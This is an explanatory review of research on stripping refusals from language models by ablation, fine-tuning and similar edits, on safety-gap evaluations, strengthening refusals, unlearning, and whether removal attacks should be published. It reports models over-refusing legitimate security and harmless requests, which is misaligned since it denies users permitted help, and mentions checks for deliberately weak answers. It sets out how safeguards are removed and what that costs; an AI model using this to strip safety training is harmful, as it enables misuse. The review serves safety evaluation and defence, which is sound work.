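OpenAI tests its models with open-ended questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, on which human experts score about 20%. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0 because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology outscored the experts. The 0 was a fair result for the released model, but it didn't measure what someone could get from that model after removing its refusals.

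Safety evaluators therefore sometimes remove a model's refusals themselves before testing it. Multiple-choice tests often don't require this, because evaluators can score the option the model rates most likely. But refusals ruin tests that ask for a written plan or have people use the model over several days.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish safety results for their models both without and with safeguards. Results without safeguards show how dangerous a model could be, and results with them show how much the safeguards help. Companies' safety reports rarely included both.

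### Measuring the safety gap

The same four researchers, from the research organisation FAR.AI, built software to make this comparison on open-weight models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The researchers found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models against attempts to remove the safeguards.

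They studied five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed safeguards by fine-tuning and by directional ablation, but only fine-tuned the 405B model because it was too large for their ablation software.

The toolkit measures three things. Compliance is the share of harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks that a model answers. Knowledge is its accuracy on WMDP, and quality is how well it answers harmless trivia questions. Ideally, the researchers would have used realistic weapons questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous. They multiply two of their measures instead:

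effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama to about 85% in the largest. Removing safeguards hardly changed this accuracy, but it raised the share of harmful questions answered from under 5% in most of the original models to up to 95%.

Suppose stripping raises compliance from 3% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama. Multiplying that 0.92 increase by WMDP accuracy gives a gap of about 0.51 for the small model (0.55 × 0.92) and 0.78 for the large one (0.85 × 0.92). So the gap grows with size mainly because larger models know more. This understates the growth, because guessing alone scores 25% on WMDP. If guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, the accuracies become 0.40 and 0.80, and the large model's gap is twice the small model's.

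With safeguards intact, most of the Llama models had an effective dangerous capability below 0.05, regardless of size. An evaluator who tested only the safeguarded versions would have concluded that the 405B model was about as safe as the 1B model.

The product is a rough measure, and it overstates the danger if a model that does well on WMDP can't give useful answers to dangerous questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern.

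Removing refusals by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while ablation hardly affected it. This damage did not show up in WMDP accuracy. An evaluator who removes refusals clumsily may therefore underestimate what a more careful attacker could do with the model, which is one reason for evaluators to want better removal methods. In their summary of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the researchers also hope that standard attacks will lead to better defences, as they did in image recognition.

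### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) examines what a skilled attacker could achieve with specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

They first trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the kind of answer the trainer wants. This produced a version that refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

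The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The hacking version hardly improved. The original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so removing refusals exposed no hidden ability. The original failed mostly because it managed time poorly, had trouble with tools and gave up too early. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0 unless the researchers gave it hints.

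OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI used the results when deciding whether to release the models. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known threats. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach that level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

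The comparison with other open models was uneven because DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking got no such training. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead and so made the test stricter on OpenAI's own model. The researchers may still have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, since they did not try further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

A more serious problem is the argument that a release adds little to what is already available. Each new open model could be only slightly more capable than the last, but after enough releases anyone could download a very dangerous one. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

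The study also helps explain why data filtering at OpenAI had disappointing results. The company had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Halving the data is much milder than removing it, so this result is weak evidence against the stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Models trained without refusals

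The developer of a closed model doesn't need abliteration to run such tests, because it can keep a version without safety training, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". Outside evaluators who have only the released weights must remove the refusals on their own.

Unrestricted versions are especially useful in experiments with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. If Claude had refused, the two groups might have done equally well no matter how much Claude knew. The indicator lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers.

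Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on its models, also covered unrestricted versions in 2026. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it placed the model below its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. In July, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 was far from able to run an influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused the task, so testing it alone couldn't have shown whether it was unable or unwilling.

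Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation on a test of influence campaigns. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and the people being influenced were simulated. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both.

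A model without refusals may still not do its best, so a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities could reflect poor effort instead of poor ability. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a description of a check in which Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from such tests, including some from a helpful-only version. Another Claude model graded the transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and unhelpfulness.

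### Cutting mistaken refusals

Refusal removal can also help people who want a model that refuses fewer harmless requests. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because the request sounds violent.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, look for a direction behind such mistakes and remove it. They calculate one vector, v, from harmful requests and another, w, from harmless requests that only sound harmful. The two vectors overlap, so removing w as it stands would also weaken justified refusals. They therefore first subtract from w the part that lies along v:

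w′ = w − (v̂ᵀw) v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. If v̂ is (1, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w′ is (0, 0.8). Take an activation of (5, 2), whose component along v̂ is 5. Projecting out w gives (2.24, −1.68), which loses more than half of that component. Projecting out w′ gives (5, 0), which keeps all of it.

Since perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers, whoever makes such an edit needs to test both kinds of refusal afterwards.

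### Do defenders benefit?

People who protect computer systems have good reason to complain about refusals. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found that leading models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. The models refused more often when told that the user had permission.

*Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested whether removing refusals helps with such work. Young cites the experiment as evidence that ablation changes willingness more than skill. It used three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, 30 legitimate security tasks and 10 harmful requests outside the scope of that work. In the table, unsafe compliance is the share of those harmful requests that a model appeared to answer with instructions.

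| Version | Security score | Security tasks refused | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.46 | 17% | 0.10 |
| Told that the work is authorised | 0.47 | 11% | 0.07 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 0.10 |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Trained on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 0.13 |

Removing one refusal direction improved the security score by 0.04 but raised unsafe compliance from 3 to 14 of 30 answers. Even the small gain is doubtful, because the same kind of edit lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models in a smaller pilot.

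Removing refusals also could not have raised scores much, because the models refused only 17% of the security tasks to begin with. If refused tasks scored 0, the models averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted. Without any refusals, their overall score would therefore have risen to only about 0.55, assuming they did as well on the tasks they had refused.

Removing four directions appears to give a better tradeoff, though this may only be because it is a weaker edit. When David and Gervais repeated the test on the 1.5B model, the four-direction version scored 0.46 on security with unsafe compliance of 0.03, close to the unmodified model.

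Training on security tasks raised scores far more than removing refusals did, which suggests that these small models mostly lacked skill. Some of that gain may come from learning the form of answer that the automatic scorer rewarded, since the training examples covered the same kinds of task. The researchers ran the resulting code for four repair tasks, and the trained version passed two while the unmodified model passed one. Four tasks are too few to show whether the training improved skill.

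So the experiment is good evidence against assuming that a stripped model is a better security assistant, but it doesn't show that defenders never benefit. In the tests by Carleo and colleagues, abliteration did help the largest coding model, which had refused every request. Defenders probably gain most from abliterating a model that is skilled enough to help but refuses often. They could also get that help without a publicly available stripped model. Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for vetted life scientists who use Mythos 5.1, and in September it planned to do the same for security professionals.

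### Strengthening refusals with a similar edit

The discovery of the refusal direction also gave developers a way to make models refuse more. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call their method rank-one safety injection. Instead of removing the refusal direction from a model's weights, it adds a push along it:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

W is a weight matrix, ŝ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of the matrix's rows, and α sets the strength of the edit. For any input, the edit adds ŝ multiplied by α and by the average of the numbers in W's original output.

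Suppose W produces (3, 1), ŝ is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 0.5. The average of 3 and 1 is 2, so the edit adds 0.5 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and the output becomes (3.6, 1.8). Its component along ŝ rises from 2.6 to 3.6. If the average were negative, the edit would lower that component instead, so the method depends on whether a model's outputs typically have a positive or negative average.

It worked on all nine ordinary chat models in the study, though some had little room to improve. The researchers used 550 harmful requests to measure refusals and 512 ordinary instructions to check that the models still helped:

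| Model | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary instructions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% |

Resistance to jailbreaks improved too. On one collection of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Most scores on general knowledge and reasoning changed little.

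Mistaken refusals increased most in the smallest Qwen model, which stopped answering about 37 of the 512 ordinary instructions. The test probably underestimates the problem, because few ordinary instructions sound dangerous. Stronger refusals are most likely to harm people who ask legitimate questions about malware or toxins, and this test doesn't represent them.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also restored refusals in four "uncensored" models. They used a system prompt to make these models refuse while they measured the direction, then left the prompt out when testing. One 8B model went from refusing 65.8% of the 550 harmful requests to refusing all of them. But its attack success rate on HarmBench fell only from 54.7% to 47.2%, although the researchers describe it as fully realigned.

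The edit can also protect a model's refusals from accidental damage. Fine-tuning on harmless data lowered Llama-2 7B's refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%. When the researchers strengthened refusals before fine-tuning, the rate was still 98.6% afterward. Strengthening them after fine-tuning instead raised the rate only from 82.7% to 85.5%.

The edit offers no such protection against abliteration, because projecting out ŝ also removes whatever the edit added. In the worked example, both the original output (3, 1) and the strengthened output (3.6, 1.8) become (1.44, −1.08). An attacker who removes the same direction therefore gets the same model as if the developer had never strengthened it.

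## What the cases share and the dispute over publishing removal research

Researchers and hobbyists have tried to remove refusals from AI models by ablation, pruning, fine-tuning and automated search, and most attempts worked. Attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model have mostly just hidden it.

| Method | What it removes | Access needed | Reported cost | Did it come from removal research? | Can someone reverse it? |
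|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | Refusals | Weights | Under $5 of computing for a 70B model | Partly, from concept erasure | Yes, by editing refusals back in, with mixed results so far |
| Pruning | Refusals | Weights | No training needed | No, from model compression | Probably, by repeating safety training |
| Fine-tuning | Refusals | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Under $0.20 for one hosted model, under $200 for an open 70B model | No | Probably, by repeating safety training |
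| Heretic | Refusals | Weights | A median of 18 or 81 minutes on one graphics processor, depending on the method | Partly | Same as for ablation |
| OpenAI's worst-case test | Refusals, in a test copy | Weights | Assumes an attacker with millions of dollars | No, from reinforcement learning | No need, since OpenAI keeps the original |
| Unlearning | Hazardous knowledge | Weights | Far less than training a new model | Yes | Yes, sometimes with ten harmless examples |
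| Tamper-resistant training | Nothing: it tries to make safeguards last | Weights, before release | As little as two minutes on one processor, but some methods cost a lot of ability | Partly | Yes, often with an attack it wasn't built for |
| Data filtering | Hazardous knowledge, before the model learns it | The training data | Under 1% extra computing on a new training run | No, from data curation | Only by supplying the knowledge again |

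Reversing the removal of refusals means making the model refuse again. This does little to help the developer, because people who removed the refusals on purpose won't want them back, and the developer has no access to their copies. If the developer removed hazardous knowledge, reversal means recovering that knowledge.

### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, put the cost of removing refusals from a 70B model below $5. The cost is low partly because models learn to refuse late in training and from little data. But attackers and defenders also need different things from a removal method.

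An attacker only needs to suppress refusals. The weights may still contain some tendency to refuse, but this hardly matters if nobody using the stripped model tries to restore it. A developer who releases weights needs to delete knowledge, because some of the people who download the model will try to recover any knowledge that was only suppressed.

Defenders often overestimate how much harmful training their safeguards can withstand. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result they know of from outside testers is resistance to several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than it looks because each step can use several examples: at eight per step, 300 steps would use 2,400 examples.

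Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Better suppression therefore gives attackers little they don't already have, and it doesn't protect open weights for long. Real deletion would help defenders much more, but it would be of little use to an attacker who just wants answers.

### Ideas that crossed over

Concept erasure contributed to refusal removal. Arditi and colleagues cite INLP and LEACE as successful uses of the idea that models represent concepts as directions, and they credit Belrose for the difference-in-means method. They also drew on research into steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. In 2023, Nina Panickssery, who worked on steering, first proposed looking for a refusal direction.

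Other groups were extracting similar directions at about the same time, according to Young. Someone would probably have found the refusal direction even if no one had tried to erase gender from biographies.

Knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, is a more direct example of borrowing. Editors treat a weight matrix W as a lookup table. A vector k, called a key, represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and the product Wk encodes a fact about it, such as its location in Paris. To change the fact, an editor adds a matrix Δ to W so that the same key gives a different result. But Δ also changes the results for other keys, and this damage builds up over thousands of edits.

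*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a way to limit the damage. It multiplies Δ by a projection P that removes the directions used by facts the editor wants to keep:

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀, because Pk₀ = 0

Here k₀ is the key of a fact to keep. Suppose k₀ is (0.6, 0.8) and the fact to change has the key (1, 0). The simplest edit acts along (1, 0), so 60% of the change also affects the fact to keep. AlphaEdit instead acts along (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to k₀. This leaves the fact to keep unchanged, and the direction still overlaps enough with (1, 0) to make the edit. Ronchetti's unlearning method uses the same kind of projection to protect harmless scientific knowledge.

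Young reports that one variant of abliteration uses AlphaEdit's constraint, so a technique for changing facts safely is now part of a method for removing refusals. It's unclear whether the constraint improves the method, because Young didn't test the variant. He warns that the constraint may block the removal of refusals if harmful and harmless requests share directions.

AlphaEdit's protection also has limits in its original use. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99% of cases, but its score for preserving closely related facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The mathematical guarantee covers only the sample of knowledge from which the editor computes P. When the researchers continued up to 10,000 edits, performance was stable until about 3,000 and got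 worse after about 5,000.

Another example is *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026), which adapts ideas from INLP and LEACE to reduce the side effects of removing refusals. Cristofano says his findings extend AlphaEdit's principle. In one 4B model, his edit and standard ablation both eliminated refusals on his test, but the model's predictions drifted from the original's by 0.044 with his edit and 2.088 with standard ablation.

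This is the best evidence for the worry that precise removal methods help attackers keep a stripped model useful, but it is fairly weak. The drift score covers only one predicted token per text, and Young found almost no correlation between a similar score and loss of ability across 56 edited models. Cristofano also tested predictions on mathematics and code, but only for the original models and his own edit, so those results aren't evidence that standard ablation did worse.

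Standard edits often do little damage anyway. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before their edit and 79.8% after it.

Fine-tuning and pruning needed no removal research. Heretic has also moved away from concept erasure, since its default method, ARA, doesn't use a refusal direction. ARA does resemble unlearning, which also tries to change one behaviour and keep the rest, but anyone with that goal might come up with a similar method.

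Defenders also use attackers' methods. ART and several other defences simulate ablation during training, and evaluators remove refusals to find out what a model can do.

### The case for removing knowledge and publishing attacks

Kuo and colleagues give a good reason to keep working on knowledge removal. Attackers who fine-tune a model are often only removing its refusals, because the model already has the hazardous knowledge. A safeguard that leaves that knowledge in place has to block every way of getting at it, and SEAM failed to block abliteration.

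Their argument shows why deletion would be valuable, but not that anyone can achieve it. Their own defence, ART, also leaves the knowledge in the weights.

The same study is a good argument for publishing attacks, since developers might otherwise have trusted SEAM's refusals. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that managing the risks of open-weight models requires openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. They checked the documentation of popular language models from ten developers and found that six mentioned selecting training data for safety, one reported tests against tampering, and none mentioned training to resist it. A developer may have done these things without reporting them, but outsiders can't rely on that, so they need to know the attacks in order to test the models themselves.

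Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can often tell the company privately and wait for a patch before publishing. But no patch can reach every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Publishing an attack may help developers protect their next model, but it also helps people attack the current one for as long as copies exist.

### Does publication add much?

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, but don't believe it substantially changes the risk of releasing open weights, since people could already strip refusals by fine-tuning. They also argue that governments and researchers need to know how fragile current safeguards are, especially as models become more capable.

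They were right that the capability wasn't new, and the price of fine-tuning would have deterred few people planning a serious crime. But lack of skill was a bigger obstacle than money, and within about a year a hobbyist had released a tool that automated the new method.

The same argument can also be made for every new paper, because each may add only a little to what was already public, even if the papers together make it much easier to strip a model's safety training. OpenAI's researchers recognised the same problem with judging each open-weight release against earlier ones.

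Young extends the argument to finished models. He released most of his edited models, mainly because comparable ones were already public. He adds that researchers need the exact weights to check his results, since rebuilding a model from its recorded settings may not reproduce it exactly. Fixed copies also give people something to test defences against. He kept the models' answers to harmful prompts private, and withheld five models because their licence may forbid sharing them.

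His reasoning is weakest for five edited versions of a model that, as far as he could find, nobody else had publicly stripped. He put them behind a form that records each person's contact details but approves everyone automatically, and he admits that this doesn't limit who can get them. Sharing them with researchers on request would have served nearly the same scientific purposes.

Lermen and colleagues reported how well their attack worked but kept the altered weights private. This seems a better default than publishing everything or nothing. A measured result is enough to warn developers and governments that a safeguard is weak, while a finished model without refusals is most useful to people who couldn't have made one. However, withholding the weights makes it harder for other researchers to check the results.

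### Checking the user instead

Removal treats every user alike, which Wybitul sees as a mistake. His example is the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher could ask this, but so could someone who wants to help a virus evade the immune system. Refusing to answer, or deleting the knowledge from the model, would deny the researcher an answer too. An attacker can also split an obviously dangerous request into several questions as ordinary as this one.

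Wybitul proposes that experts sort sensitive topics into categories, each with its own requirement. Users might need an ID check for moderate-risk laboratory protocols and a biosafety certificate for the riskiest subjects. He says an ID check can cost under $2, and estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

The effect would be much larger than that average for some people, such as a virologist, who could be affected for most of the working day. Wybitul also acknowledges that tying requests to real identities creates a risk of surveillance, and that some countries may not issue suitable certificates.

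The proposal works only if a company hosts the model and can check who is asking. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the check, so access control can't replace deletion for open-weight models.

In one of Wybitul's possible designs, a developer would first use unlearning to remove the sensitive subjects, then train a new model that stores each of them in its own module. A module would switch on when its subject came up, and the system would check whether the user had permission. An attacker who kept a module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge. The design is theoretical, but if it worked, a developer could presumably leave the sensitive modules out of an open release. Research on removal and on access control could then support each other.

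### A simple model of exposure

A toy model can show when better removal methods would reduce risk:

exposure = S × K

S is the chance that someone strips a model's refusals, K is the share of its original hazardous capability that remains, and exposure is S times K. Suppose, purely for illustration, that S is 0.90 and K is 1, so exposure is 0.90. Better removal methods then raise S to 0.95. Exposure falls to 0.38 if those methods also reduce K to 0.4, but rises to 0.95 if K stays at 1.

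In this example, exposure falls if K drops below 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. Removing a little over 5% of the hazardous capability is enough because S was already high and had little room to rise. The trade-off is much worse when refusals still work well. If better methods doubled S from 0.10 to 0.20, K would have to drop below 0.5 for exposure to fall.

Test scores give a rough estimate of K. On WMDP's biology questions, the original Zephyr-7B scored 39.4 points above guessing, and the version treated with RMU scored 4.9 points above, which puts K at about 0.12. After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples, the RMU version scored 36.6 points above guessing, so K rose to 0.93. With S at 0.95, exposure would be 0.88, only slightly below the initial 0.90.

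For the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, the same calculation gives a K of about 0.58 on multiple-choice questions and about 0 on the version that hid the other options. Both figures describe the model before any attempt to teach it the missing material. For an open-weight developer, the value after a serious attack matters most.

### Where the model breaks down

A company that hosts a model can cut off an attacker who gets past the refusals, but with open weights, one successful edit lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy of the edited model.

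Multiplying S by K also assumes that the two are unrelated. Suppose two equally large groups of people have the same unlearned model. In one group, nobody strips the model's refusals or tries to recover its knowledge, and K is 0.1. In the other, everyone does both, and K is 0.9. S and K both average 0.5, so multiplying them gives an exposure of 0.25. The true figure is 0.45, because the same people strip the refusals and restore the knowledge.

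Changing a model's knowledge can also affect its refusals directly. Suresh and Hariharan found that large numbers of AlphaEdit edits worsened both general skills and refusal behaviour. A method designed to preserve existing knowledge can therefore still damage a safeguard. The edits changed ordinary facts, so the result doesn't show what deleting knowledge of pathogens would do. If unlearning had the same effect, lowering K would raise S.

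K also excludes knowledge that the model gets from its prompt or a search tool. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find answers online more effectively than other people do, so a model that knows nothing about a field might also search for answers badly. They know of no direct test of this in large models. If it's true, deletion would still offer some protection against a model with internet access, though less than we would estimate from K.

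Finally, the model covers the removal of only one safety trait, refusals. But developers may come to rely on deeper traits, such as honesty, in systems that act with little supervision. A method that could truly delete knowledge of virology might also delete such a trait, and neither a prompt nor brief retraining would restore it.

Evidence of anything similar is faint so far. Arditi and colleagues found that scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models avoid common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model from each of the five families they tested. They note that the questions cover subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. The drop may therefore come from removing refusals rather than from making the models less honest.

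Someone who wanted to misuse a model would still only need to suppress such a trait. Permanent deletion would mainly hurt people who got an altered copy and wanted to make it safe again. They could go back to the original model if they knew which one it was and could still get a clean copy.
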